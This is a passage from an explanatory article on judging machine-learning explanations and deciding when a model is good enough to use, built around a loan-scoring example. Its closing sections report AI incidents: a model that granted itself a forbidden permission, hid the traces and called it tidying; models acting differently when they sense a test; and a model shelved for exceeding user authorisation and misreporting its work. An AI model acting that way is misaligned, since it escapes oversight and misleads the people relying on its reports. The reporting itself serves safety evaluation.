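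Twenty-five people tried the tool online. When they hadn't recognised a false statement from the original chart, they identified the mistake 56% of the time after seeing the new chart. Of all participants, 84% called the additions very helpful. Nuthalapati and colleagues describe the study as preliminary. It had no comparison group, so some participants might have found the mistakes by taking a second look. In a separate interview, one user said that typing out an insight had made him think critically. If so, analysts might get part of the benefit by writing down their claims without the tool.

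A precise claim can still be about the wrong thing. In the diabetes example, the user wrote about the disease, but the tool tested a claim about attributions. If the lender's analyst typed "credit history mattered more than income", a tool of this kind would compare the two bars in the analyst's chart and confirm the statement, because credit history has the longer bar. The analyst would then become more confident in the mistaken note.

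### When explanation methods disagree

Conflicting charts should give an analyst a reason to keep looking. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. It also found that practitioners had no principled, well-established way to resolve these conflicts. It warns that they may therefore rely on misleading explanations when they decide which models to deploy.

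The more recent study by Naqvi and colleagues concerns a related conflict, between an explanation and an expert's expectations. Experts checked the SHAP plots against their own knowledge and often dismissed them. In most cases they wrote their own code to confirm an assumption, or tried another method they considered more appropriate. Testing an assumption with code is reasonable, but choosing a method because its results look more familiar just reintroduces the analyst's expectations.

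Dismissing an odd result can also hide a real fault. Several of the experts blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly identified the source. If the lender's tool showed an abrupt change at zero years of credit history, an analyst who distrusted the tool might ignore the change and never discover that the zeros stand for missing entries. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues' interface shows several methods side by side, which makes disagreements easier to notice, but the analyst still has to work out what caused them.

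Sometimes both charts are right because they answer different questions, as conflicting faithfulness scores do. An analyst who already suspects a short credit history could pick the chart that puts credit history first and stop. It would be better to use the disagreement to decide what to test next. For the lender's model, that means removing income and turnover together.

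## When is it reasonable to stop examining a decision?

Analysts often stop when they feel satisfied, but that feeling is a poor sign that they are right. A stopping rule replaces it with a stated condition, such as a score to reach or a test to pass. An analyst may still meet the condition with a false interpretation, or may never meet it and keep looking long after nothing useful is left to find.

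### Running out of questions

Gilpin and colleagues take one possible stopping condition from the philosophy of explanation. If someone can phrase their question about a system as a "why" question, it is answered when they can no longer keep asking why.

It is reasonable to stop examining a decision when the reasons for it reach a point that nobody disputes. Suppose a lender's software turns away everyone under 18 before the model computes a score. A 17-year-old applicant gets no loan because of their age, and age matters because the lender can't enforce a loan contract against a minor. Someone could go on to ask why the law protects minors, but that question is no longer about the lender's software.

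Reasons drawn from the trees have no such clear stopping point. The score is low partly because many trees test whether income is above $35,000. They test that value because it fitted past repayments, and people below it repaid less often for reasons an economist could study for years. The analyst has to decide where questions about the model end, without help from the rule. Gilpin and colleagues also distinguish "why" from "why should". An analyst may know why the model penalises a short credit history and still wonder whether it should.

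Running out of questions too early is the greater danger. The analyst who blamed the refusal on a short credit history had no more questions because the bar chart and the counterfactual seemed to agree. Gilpin and colleagues repeat a warning that researchers who rely on people's judgements of explanations may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones, and a persuasive explanation stops people from asking questions. Letting someone else ask the questions helps. The applicant would probably want to know whether a better-paid job would have been enough, and looking for the answer might have exposed the mistake. But then the rule depends on finding a person who thinks of the right question.

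### Meeting a standard set in advance

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for taking the first option that meets an acceptable standard. An analyst can do the same by setting a standard for explanations and stopping at the first one that meets it.

Some research on neural networks works this way. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) describes the search for the circuit behind some behaviour as

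minimise |*C*| subject to φ(*C*) ≥ θ,

where |*C*| is the size of the circuit, φ(*C*) is how well it preserves the behaviour, and θ is the lowest acceptable value. Anyone can check whether a result reaches θ, and an analyst who wrote θ down beforehand can't quietly lower it at the end of a long day. Simon himself expected people to lower their standards when nothing acceptable turned up. That is sensible for someone selling a house, but an analyst who does it is back to stopping when tired.

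A more serious problem is that the first acceptable answer depends on where the search starts. Take the applicant whom the lender refused by a wide margin, with a refusal score of 0.9. Suppose a rationale is acceptable if it keeps the score at 0.8 or more by itself. One analyst tries income first, gets 0.8 and stops. Another does the same with turnover. Neither learns that either feature is enough by itself, so neither can warn the applicant that correcting only one of them would not reverse the refusal. Raising the standard to 0.9 doesn't help, because income and turnover each reach it when combined with credit history.

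The level of the standard also needs a justification, as did REX's threshold for holding back weak explanations.

### Predicting what the model will do

Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. That suggests a stricter rule, where the analyst stops once the interpretation correctly predicts how the model responds to changes nobody has tried.

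The credit-history note would have failed because it implies that removing the history raises the score more than removing income and turnover together, when in fact it raises the score less.

Many predictions are too easy to count as evidence for an interpretation, though. If 95% of small changes leave a refusal in place, someone who knows nothing about the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "still refused". A test only helps if rival interpretations predict different results. Peng and Hicks (2024), in *Modeling Data Analytic Iteration With Probabilistic Outcome Sets*, define a tool as informative about two hypotheses if its expected output differs between them. The lender's analyst would learn more from one such test than from a hundred small changes to income. For example, the analyst could give the applicant the income and turnover of a typical approved applicant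 and keep the credit history at two years. The model should approve if money was the larger obstacle, and should probably still refuse if credit history was.

*EVM* (Kale, Guo and colleagues, 2023) builds comparisons of this sort into a tool for exploring data. The user draws a chart and writes an interpretation as a statistical model, and the tool plots that model's predictions beside the real data. In the paper's example, an analyst notices that pupils' absences vary with the hours they study, and wonders if this only reflects how educated their guardians are. A model with guardian education alone roughly reproduces the pattern. Adding study time captures the highest number of absences better, so he concludes that both matter.

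Twelve data analysts explored one dataset without these checks and then another with them, for 25 minutes each. With the checks, most settled into one or two long series of improvements to a model. Five worked out in detail how the data might have arisen, and one said describing a model had made them consider for the first time which values were possible. Four others fixated on how the checks worked, or on matching the shape of a plot without thinking about what it meant. Two participants neglected most of the dataset. Everyone used the checks second, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the change.

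The study also shows that a failed prediction reveals little about its cause. All twelve began with a normal distribution, which allows negative values, although the number of school absences can't be negative. When the predictions didn't fit, eleven first added variables instead of changing the distribution.

Kale and colleagues worry that such a tool could give analysts false assurance. The tool fits each model to the same data it then displays for comparison, which makes a good match easier to get. They recommend that future tools set aside some data for testing. The lender's analyst can similarly test an interpretation on changes they hadn't seen when they formed it.

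It remains to say how many correct predictions are enough. An analyst who looks at the tally after every test and stops when it looks good may be stopping on a lucky run. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a method for this situation, the *sequential probability ratio test*. The analyst states two hypotheses, for example that the interpretation predicts 95% of the model's responses or only 80%. Starting from 1, they multiply a running total by the ratio of the two probabilities of each result:

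- a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19;
- a wrong prediction multiplies it by 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25.

To keep the chance of each kind of mistake to about 5%, the analyst accepts the interpretation when the total reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and rejects it when the total falls to 1/19. Acceptance takes 18 correct predictions if none are wrong, and each wrong prediction adds about eight to the number of correct ones required. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

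The guarantee applies only if the analyst draws the changes at random from a stated collection. Raising income by $100, then $200, then $300 is close to running one test three times. An interpretation that correctly predicts the effects of 95% of all possible changes may still be wrong about the few that the applicant could really make, so the analyst should draw from those if the interpretation is meant for the applicant. Even then, "the model relies on income" and "the model relies on turnover" will both pass if every change in the collection moves income and turnover together.

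### Explaining most of the computation

An analyst who can see inside a model might stop examining a decision when little of the computation is left unexplained, instead of relying on predictions of what the model does. *Attribution graphs* of language models are a good test of this rule because researchers have developed scores for how much of the computation a graph covers.

*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), presented these graphs. Each graph covers one output for one prompt. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", a model completes the acronym with "DAG", and the graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to that output. Building a graph takes four steps.

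1. Researchers train a substitute for the network's MLP layers, which process the information at each word separately. The substitute has up to millions of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". (The paper calls them features, but they are patterns inside the network, not facts about an input like income.)
2. They run the prompt and add a correction wherever the substitute's result differs from the original's, so that the output for this prompt is exactly the same.
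3. They hold the network's attention fixed. Attention governs how much each word draws on the words before it.
4. They draw a node for every active unit, word of the prompt, correction and likely output, and an arrow for each direct effect. The corrections are called *error nodes*.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so researchers prune the graph. They ignore the sign of each arrow's strength and scale the arrows into each node to add up to 1. If *A* is the matrix of these numbers, then

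*B* = *A* + *A*<sup>2</sup> + *A*<sup>3</sup> + …

gives the influence of each node on every other along all paths, with direct effects in *A*, two-step paths in *A*<sup>2</sup>, and so on. By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph readable.

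Two scores measure coverage. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. *Replacement* is the share of the influence on the output that starts from the prompt's words rather than error nodes. Suppose a word influences the output through two units in sequence, and at each of the three steps 20% of the input comes from an error node. Completeness is then 0.8, but replacement is 0.8<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.51.

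Pruned nodes count as errors, so a smaller graph gets a lower score. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for only one prompt, which also involves an acronym.

| Pruning threshold for nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Most graphs are harder to read than one with 55 nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same default thresholds to an image generator and reports graphs with a median of 310 nodes for one kind of target and 493 for another.

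A low score is a good reason to keep examining a decision. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

A high score is a much weaker reason to stop, as the lender's model shows. An analyst with a printout of its trees has an explanation of the whole computation but can still blame the wrong feature. A small share of the computation can also decide the outcome. Suppose 400 trees give an applicant an average of 0.499, just below the cut-off, and one of them tests the postcode. With a different postcode, that tree's estimate would have been 0.8 higher, which would have raised the average to 0.501 and led the model to approve the application. An analyst who had explained the other 399 trees would have covered more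 than 99% of the model but missed the reason for the refusal.

An explanation of a language model can leave out the most interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended and offered three answers, of which (B) was 1945. Their graph of the model's computation traced the answer "B" to a unit that was active after "(b)" and responded to correct answers. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in attention, which the method holds fixed. Coverage scores leave out such steps. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs, now also supports a version from the group OpenMOSS that includes attention, so this gap may be closing.

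The scores don't test the analyst's descriptions either. People label the units, and usually combine several into a group with one name. If an analyst swapped the names of two groups, completeness would stay the same but the account of the model would be false. Ameisen and colleagues made labelling mistakes even in simple arithmetic. They once took a unit for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to be a unit for any sum ending in 5. *ADAG* (2026) saves work by grouping and describing the nodes automatically, but someone still has to check whether the descriptions are right. Ameisen and colleagues also publish simplified diagrams of their graphs. They deliberately don't measure how much these diagrams cover, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull.

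How much of a computation an analyst has explained also depends on the units used. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces circuits through the network's own neurons instead of a trained substitute, and finds that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar test. Two analysts using different units could each explain 80% of a computation and give descriptions that are hard to reconcile.

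Finally, the graph describes the substitute, which may reach the same output as the original model by a different route. To check, Ameisen and colleagues change units in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. One graph suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by working out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths. When they suppressed the units for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Across many pairs of units, the first unit's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first unit in the original model. Agreement was reasonable one layer after a change but became much worse over later layers.

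In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses to test by experiment. They compare a graph to an execution trace, a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes Hanna and Ameisen's study of whether language models plan their rhymes. They organised the study around two conditions that could turn out false. The relevant units have to predict the rhyming word before the model produces it, and they have to affect which word it produces. Such conditions give an analyst a better reason to stop than a coverage score does, because they concern the claim the analyst wants to make.

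### When more information wouldn't change the action

An interpretation can pass every test so far and still leave something to learn. Peng and Hicks measure how much an analyst learns from each step of an analysis. Before each step, the analyst names the results they expect and gives them a probability *p*, above 0.5 but below 1. An expected result provides −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits of information, and an unexpected one provides −log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*). An analyst who is 95% sure that two variables rise together gains 0.07 bits by finding that they do and 4.3 bits by finding that they don't, so the expected gain is 0.29 bits.

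Both amounts are always above zero, so an analyst who waits until there is nothing left to learn will never stop. Peng and Hicks leave a formal stopping criterion to later work, but their measure can show that it is too early to stop. They suggest comparing the information an analyst expected with the information the analyst got. Over ten steps at 95% confidence, the analyst expects about 2.9 bits in total. If three of the ten results are surprises, the total is about 13.5 bits, so the analyst understands the data less well than they thought.

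However, information may have nothing to do with the decision. An analyst who finds out whether most applications arrived before noon may gain nearly one bit but learn nothing about the refusal. In decision theory, the value of information depends instead on how much it improves what someone does.

Suppose the lender's analyst reviews each refusal before it becomes final. Some refusals rest on an improper ground, such as a missing credit history recorded as zero. The analyst can uphold the refusal or escalate it to a senior officer, who always finds out whether the ground is proper. Escalating costs 20, and upholding an improper refusal costs 100. If 10% of refusals have an improper ground, upholding costs 0.10 × 100 = 10 on average, less than the 20 for escalating.

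The analyst could first run a check that catches 80% of improper grounds and wrongly flags 10% of proper ones. These are the results for 1,000 refusals.

| | Improper ground | Proper ground | Chance that the ground is improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 80 / 170 = 47% |
| Clear | 20 | 810 | 20 / 830 = 2.4% |

After an alarm, upholding would cost 47 on average, so the analyst escalates for 20. After a clear result, upholding costs 2.4 on average. The average cost with the check is therefore 0.17 × 20 + 0.83 × 2.4 = 5.4. Without the check it is 10, so the check is worth running if it costs less than 4.6.

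If the first check raises no alarm, the analyst might consider a second, independent check with the same error rates. Among the 830 remaining refusals, it would flag 16 of the 20 improper ones and 81 of the 810 proper ones. Even after an alarm, the chance of an improper ground would be 16 / 97 = 16.5%, and upholding would have an expected loss of 16.5, compared with 20 for escalating. The second check is therefore worth nothing, because the analyst would uphold the refusal whatever the result. In Peng and Hicks's terms, the two checks differ little, with expected gains of 0.66 bits from the first and 0.52 from the second.

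If the first check had raised an alarm, a second would be worth about 2, because a clear result would make upholding the decision the better choice after all.

An analyst who applies this reasoning only one step ahead can also stop too early. After a first check raises no alarm, a second is worthless on its own, but it can be useful if the analyst is prepared to follow an alarm with a third. Of the 97 refusals that the second check flags, the third would flag about 21, and about 13 of those (61%) would be improper, which is easily enough to justify escalating. The plan reduces the average loss by about 1.0 per refusal and seldom requires the third check, so it is worthwhile if the burden of each check is less than about 0.9 on the same scale.

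Wald's test gives a different stopping rule for the same checks. An alarm multiplies the running total by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and a clear result multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22. With error rates of 5%, the analyst would stop after two alarms or two clear results, but never after a single check. The test therefore requires a second check even in this case, where the cost calculation shows that it is worthless. Wald's thresholds limit how often the analyst makes a mistake, but they don't depend on how common improper grounds are or how harmful a mistake would be.

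The analyst can use the cost calculation to decide when to stop, but only for one decision. Here the analyst can uphold the refusal without knowing whether money or credit history was the larger obstacle, since both are proper grounds. If the lender must also send the applicant a notice giving the main reasons, choosing those reasons is a second decision, and the analyst may have to look further before making it.

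The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose an improper refusal costs the applicant 100 but the lender only 15, and escalating costs the lender 20. A lender that ignores the applicant's loss would never escalate. No check could change what it does, so by this rule it could stop before examining anything.

### Checks that make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the two checks are independent, meaning that an improper refusal missed by the first is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Two bar charts that are both made by removing one feature at a time are not independent. If the model relies on an improper feature that has a near-duplicate, that feature's bar will be short in both charts.

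Suppose an improper refusal costs 2,000 instead of 100, perhaps because the lender would have to pay a fine. The lender should then escalate whenever the chance of an improper ground is above 1%. One clear check leaves the chance at 2.4%, which is too high. A clear result from a second, independent check would reduce it to 0.5%, and the lender could uphold the refusal at an average cost of about 11. But if the second check misses exactly what the first one misses, the chance is still 2.4%, and upholding costs 48 on average, more than twice as much as escalating.

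A different kind of check can be more useful than repeating the first, even if it is less accurate. An independent check that catches only 60% of improper grounds would lower the chance that the decision rests on them to about 1.1%, while repeating the first check wouldn't lower it at all. If the first check was a bar chart, the second could be changing several features together.

The lender may not know the error rates either. If a check catches a share *d* of improper grounds and wrongly flags a share *f* of proper ones, its value under the original costs is

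8*d* − 18*f*, or zero if this is negative.

With *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, this gives the earlier figure of 4.6. A check that catches only 40% is worth 1.4, and one that catches 20% is worth nothing. False alarms matter even more, since a check that catches 80% becomes worthless once it flags about 36% of proper grounds. The 10% share of refusals with an improper ground is also uncertain. If it were only 2%, an alarm would raise the chance of an improper ground to 14%, and even the original check would be worth nothing.

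The lender can estimate *d* by planting improper grounds in practice applications. If it plants 20 and the check catches 16, the true value of *d* could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. With *f* still at 0.1, the check is worth between 2.7 and 5.7. The lender should therefore run the check if the analyst's time costs 2, but not if it costs 6. If the time costs 4, the lender needs to plant more cases to decide. Even with more cases, real improper grounds may be harder to find than planted ones.

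## When is a model good enough to use?

After an analyst examines one refused loan application, the lender still has to decide whether to use the model to score the next thousand applicants. The decision depends on what the lender uses the model for, how much harm its mistakes do, and what would happen without it.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and the lender compares two models with its loan officers, who make the decisions now. An unpaid loan costs the lender $4,000. Refusing someone who would have repaid costs the lender $500 in lost interest and costs the applicant $5,000, because they have to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate.

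| | Bad loans approved | Good applicants refused | Accuracy | Cost to the lender | Cost including applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 | 20 | 90% | $330,000 | $430,000 |
| Model 2 | 20 | 80 | 90% | $120,000 | $520,000 |
| Loan officers | 60 | 90 | 85% | $285,000 | $735,000 |

The two models are equally accurate, and both are more accurate than the officers. But a lender that counts only its own money should prefer its officers to Model 1. If it also counts the applicants' losses, Model 1 is the best of the three and the officers are the worst. If the lender were only deciding who gets a leaflet about loans, mistakes would cost so little that either model would do.

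### Equal scores, different behaviour

The figures in such a table come from past applications, and a model can do well on those and badly on new ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a common reason. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. Developers can't tell from the score which of these models they have, and the models may behave quite differently on data from other sources.

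A simple example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D* per day, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 the rate is 0.2, and with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2 it is also 0.2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, and less than 5% in the second.

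Another of their experiments closely resembles the lender's problem with income and turnover. Geneticists predict traits such as eye pressure by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Because a lot of these nearly duplicate one another, they usually sort the variants into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that differed in which variants they kept. The models did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as "non-British". Across the models, performance on the two groups was only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

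Neural networks can differ in this way even when their developers change nothing on purpose. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting point of training. All scored close to 75.9% on the standard test. In vision, medical imaging, language and health records, they found that choices as arbitrary as the seed affected how well models performed on tests designed to resemble real use.

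An underspecified training procedure may produce a sound model on one run and a fragile one on the next. In other cases, every accurate model shares the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious patches. Retraining it on the same pictures would probably reproduce the fault.

They recommend *stress tests*, which check specific behaviour that ordinary test accuracy doesn't cover. The lender could run three kinds:

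- measure accuracy separately for groups of applicants, such as those with missing credit histories;
- measure accuracy on applicants from a region that was absent from the training data;
- change one thing in an application, such as turnover, and check that the score responds as it should.

### What the model's reasons can add

A stress test covers only the changes somebody thought of, and examining what a model relies on can suggest which changes to try. Suppose two of the lender's models have the same test score, but an analyst finds that one relies on turnover and the other on income. If the lender is about to start counting transfers between a customer's own accounts as turnover, the analyst can predict that the first model will approve many more people, and knows to test it with higher turnovers.

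The basis for a model's decisions can also be a reason not to use it, even if it performs well. If a lender's model turns down applicants because of a postcode that stands in for race, the lender has grounds to reject the model, however well postcodes predict repayment.

It is less clear how often this works in practice. In the experiment with dog breeds, people mostly failed to reject a faulty model unless someone had warned them and given them the right tool. A model's reasons also matter less when conditions are stable and the lender already has several years of good repayment records.

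### From 300 decisions to the whole model

The lender could examine a sample of decisions to estimate how often the model goes wrong. Suppose an analyst draws 300 at random, examines each as far as their stopping rule requires, and looks for faults such as a refusal on an improper ground, but finds none.

If a share *p* of all the model's decisions are faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the fault rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

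*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If more than 1% of decisions were faulty, a sample of 300 would contain no faulty ones less than one time in 20. When a sample of *n* decisions has no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions. At 15 minutes each, that is 750 hours of work instead of 75. With a bound of 1%, a lender with 20,000 applications a year could still be making up to 200 faulty decisions.

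The calculation assumes that the analyst notices every fault. If the analyst catches only a share *d* of them, the bound is about 1% divided by *d*, which is 2% when *d* is a half and 5% when it is a fifth. The lender can estimate *d* by planting faults. If the analyst catches 16 out of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the plausible range goes down to 56%. A cautious lender would use 56%, which gives a bound of 1.8%.

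Even when the bound for all applicants is low, the rate in a small group can be much higher. If only 15 of the 300 applicants had missing credit histories, the same calculation for those 15 gives an upper bound of 18%. Some faults can be seen only by comparing decisions. Each refusal of a woman with a short credit history may look proper until someone notices that the model approves men with the same history.

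Most importantly, the bound holds only if the analyst draws the decisions at random, and visual exploration encourages people to hand-pick them. Suppose the faulty decisions are exactly those for the 2% of applications with missing histories, which form one thin bar at the edge of a histogram. An analyst who drags across the tall bars could examine 3,000 applications without finding a fault. The formula would then give an upper bound of 0.1% when the true rate is 2%. An analyst who looks for odd cases will find faults sooner, but would overestimate the overall rate by using the share of faults among those cases.

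The lender can still use both methods if it keeps them separate. The analyst first explores freely to find faults. The tool then draws a random sample to estimate how common those faults are, and the analyst examines every item in it without replacing the dull ones. If the lender repairs a fault and retrains the model, it needs a new sample, because the old one came from the previous model.

### Ways to set the standard

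Someone also has to decide what fault rate is acceptable. The lender could set a threshold in advance, based on the model's savings and the harm from faulty decisions. If the model saves $40 per application and a faulty decision does $4,000 of harm, using the model is worthwhile as long as the fault rate is below 40 / 4,000 = 1%. A single threshold still lets the lender offset harm to a small group with savings on everyone else, so the lender may need a separate limit for each group. Developers may also tune a model until it passes a familiar test, which is a reason to draw new cases each time.

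The lender could instead compare the model with current practice, and use it if it does better than the officers. This is hard to measure because the lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so it would have to approve some randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. Even a model that does better may not be good enough, since current practice may be bad and the model's mistakes may be more concentrated than the officers'. Some officers might approve applicants with a missing history, for example, while the model refuses nearly all of them.

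Comparing the model with the loan officers is reasonable for the first model, because the lender has to choose between them, and rejecting a better model because it falls short of an ideal leaves people worse off. The comparison is less reasonable once each new model only has to come close to the previous one, since ten replacements that each lose one percentage point would take accuracy from 90% to 80%. A fixed minimum accuracy would prevent this.

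A visual tool can help when there are many models to choose from. *A User-based Visual Analytics Workflow for Exploratory Model Analysis* (Cashman, Humayoun and colleagues, 2018) describes a process in which software generates candidate models, sometimes hundreds, and users compare their predictions on held-out data. An early study with four expert users suggested that ranking the candidates by one score was often not enough. For instance, two cancer models can be equally accurate even though one misses fewer cancers. The tool therefore shows which kinds of mistakes each model makes and links them to individual cases.

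But the best candidate may still be bad, and picking it for its high test score makes it look better than it is. If 100 models are all 85% accurate and the lender tests each on 1,000 applications, the best will score about 88% by luck, assuming the models make independent mistakes. Models trained on the same data make similar mistakes, so the real effect is usually smaller. The lender can test the chosen model again on applications that played no part in the choice. It can also include its officers among the candidates.

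A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for railways and nuclear plants. In its safety case, the lender might claim that improper refusals are rare, that officers catch most of those that occur, and that it would notice if either stopped being true. Each claim would have its own evidence, so a reader could see which claims rest on the random sample and which on the officers.

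Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this kind of structure. It concerns misalignment, which is behaviour by a language model that goes against its developer's intentions. Its numbered claims include that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the possible threats. A separate section lists limitations, such as the possibility that models are better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes.

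The people who write a model's safety case usually want to release the model, so they may choose favourable evidence. A long argument can also be weaker than it looks. If it needs five independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

Independent layers of protection can make it easier to argue that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview starts from the premise that a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. If there were a 1% chance of an attempt and a 10% chance of it getting past the safeguards, the chance of harm would be 0.1%. Multiplying the two chances is not valid if the same ability makes a model both more likely to try and better at avoiding detection.

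Outside review is the usual way to guard against authors' bias. Anthropic gave the full text of its 2025 pilot risk report to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Reviewers also need to know what would count against the conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2, a later model, does not make clear what result would have crossed a threshold.

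Anthropic has changed its conclusion at least once. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the "low" rating and referred readers to the August report. Reusing an argument is reasonable if its premises still hold for the new model, but someone has to check that they do.

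### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers will have to test them against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, reduce the risks until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act doesn't define. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

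The EU's data-protection law already restricts decisions with serious effects that a system makes without human involvement. Where the law allows such decisions, it generally gives people the right to human review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 the court ruled that the applicant is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

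In the United States, Regulation B comes closer to an acceptance test. A credit-scoring system may use an applicant's age to predict repayment only if it is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The developer has to validate the system with accepted statistical methods, and the lender has to revalidate it periodically. Even then, the system must not count an elderly applicant's age against them. The regulation doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so lenders must still decide how good their models have to be.

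### Interpretability in release decisions

Developers of large language models publish *system cards*, which describe the tests they ran before release. In the 2026 cards and risk reports, evidence from inside the network mostly supplements evidence from behaviour. In February, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods, including attribution graphs, as practical tools for assessing Claude Opus 4.6.

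In the April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on behavioural audits, internal use, monitoring during training and experience with earlier models. It argued that if those earlier models had been pursuing harmful goals, people would have seen warning signs while using them. It added that it was "further reassured by the limited amount" of work it had done on recent models' internals, but its argument would have been much the same without that work.

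But evidence from inside a network can change how people understand an action. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Mythos Preview that inserted code to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had. It then removed the traces, with a comment describing this as innocent tidying. Researchers found active internal patterns associated with concealment, and a tool that translates the network's internal values into words labelled the step "cleanup to avoid detection". Someone who read only the model's comment might have believed it. The tool's output needs the same tests of faithfulness as any other explanation.

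By June, these methods had their own chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which separates "primary behavioral evidence" from analyses of the model's internals. The behavioural evidence and targeted tests fill nearly 60 pages, and the internal analyses about 20. Page counts are only a rough guide to importance, but the heading fairly clearly puts behavioural evidence first. Anthropic concluded from the internal analyses that the model recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Researchers also suppressed the internal signs that the model was thinking about a grader, which changed how it communicated in coding tasks.

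That experiment addresses the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a behavioural test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic measures how common this recognition is but barely estimates its effect. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts contained internal evidence that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. If the model never misbehaved in those transcripts and behaved normally in the rest, its fault rate in real use would be 1 / 0.57 = 1.75 times the rate in the tests. If awareness hardly affects misbehaviour, almost no correction is needed. Readers can't choose between these estimates if a developer reports only the 43%.

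OpenAI also relies mainly on behaviour. The alignment chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, simulations based on the company's own coding traffic, and evaluations by outside groups. Another chapter covers monitorability, including whether people can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning.

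### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short in keeping to what users had authorised and in accurately telling them what it had done. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name.

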